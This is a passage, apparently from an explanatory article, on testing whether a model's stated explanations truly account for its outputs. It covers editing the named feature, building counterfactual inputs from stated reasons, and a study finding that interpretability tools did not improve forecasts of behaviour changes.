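| Postcode in place of income | Accurate | Change the postcode and keep the income | The forecast changes but the model's output doesn't |
| Table of past outputs | Accurate if similar inputs are in the table | Use inputs unlike any in the table | The table gives no forecast or an unreliable one |
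| Correct account that is too long | Poor when people make them | Let a program follow the account | The forecasts are exact |
| Restated facts | Better than without the explanation | Replace the explanation with a neutral summary of the input | The improvement remains |

Changing the named feature is the most informative of these tests, but an edit may alter several things at once, and language models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. *Would this change your answer?* therefore compares 30 responses to each version of a prompt. It counts an edit as effective if the behaviour becomes at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15 points. Parcalabescu and Frank also note that inserted words can shift a model's attention to a different part of the input, so an explanation that doesn't mention those words may still be right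 about what drove the new answer.

A tester can also build a new input from the stated reasons alone and check whether the output stays the same. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is her debt, the model should also refuse an otherwise typical applicant with the same debt. If it approves that applicant, the explanation is incomplete.

None of these tests reveals the mechanism, and tools that look inside a model don't yet reveal it either. *Would this change your answer?* gave forecasters three tools that read a network's internal activity, and none of them improved forecasts of how an edit would change the model's behaviour. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But in cases where the edit did change the behaviour, the output of the one tool the researchers checked described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time. The study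 excluded tools that alter the internal activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment that the forecasters had to predict. A tester checking an account of the mechanism can use such tools, altering the internal step it describes to see whether the output changes as the account predicts.
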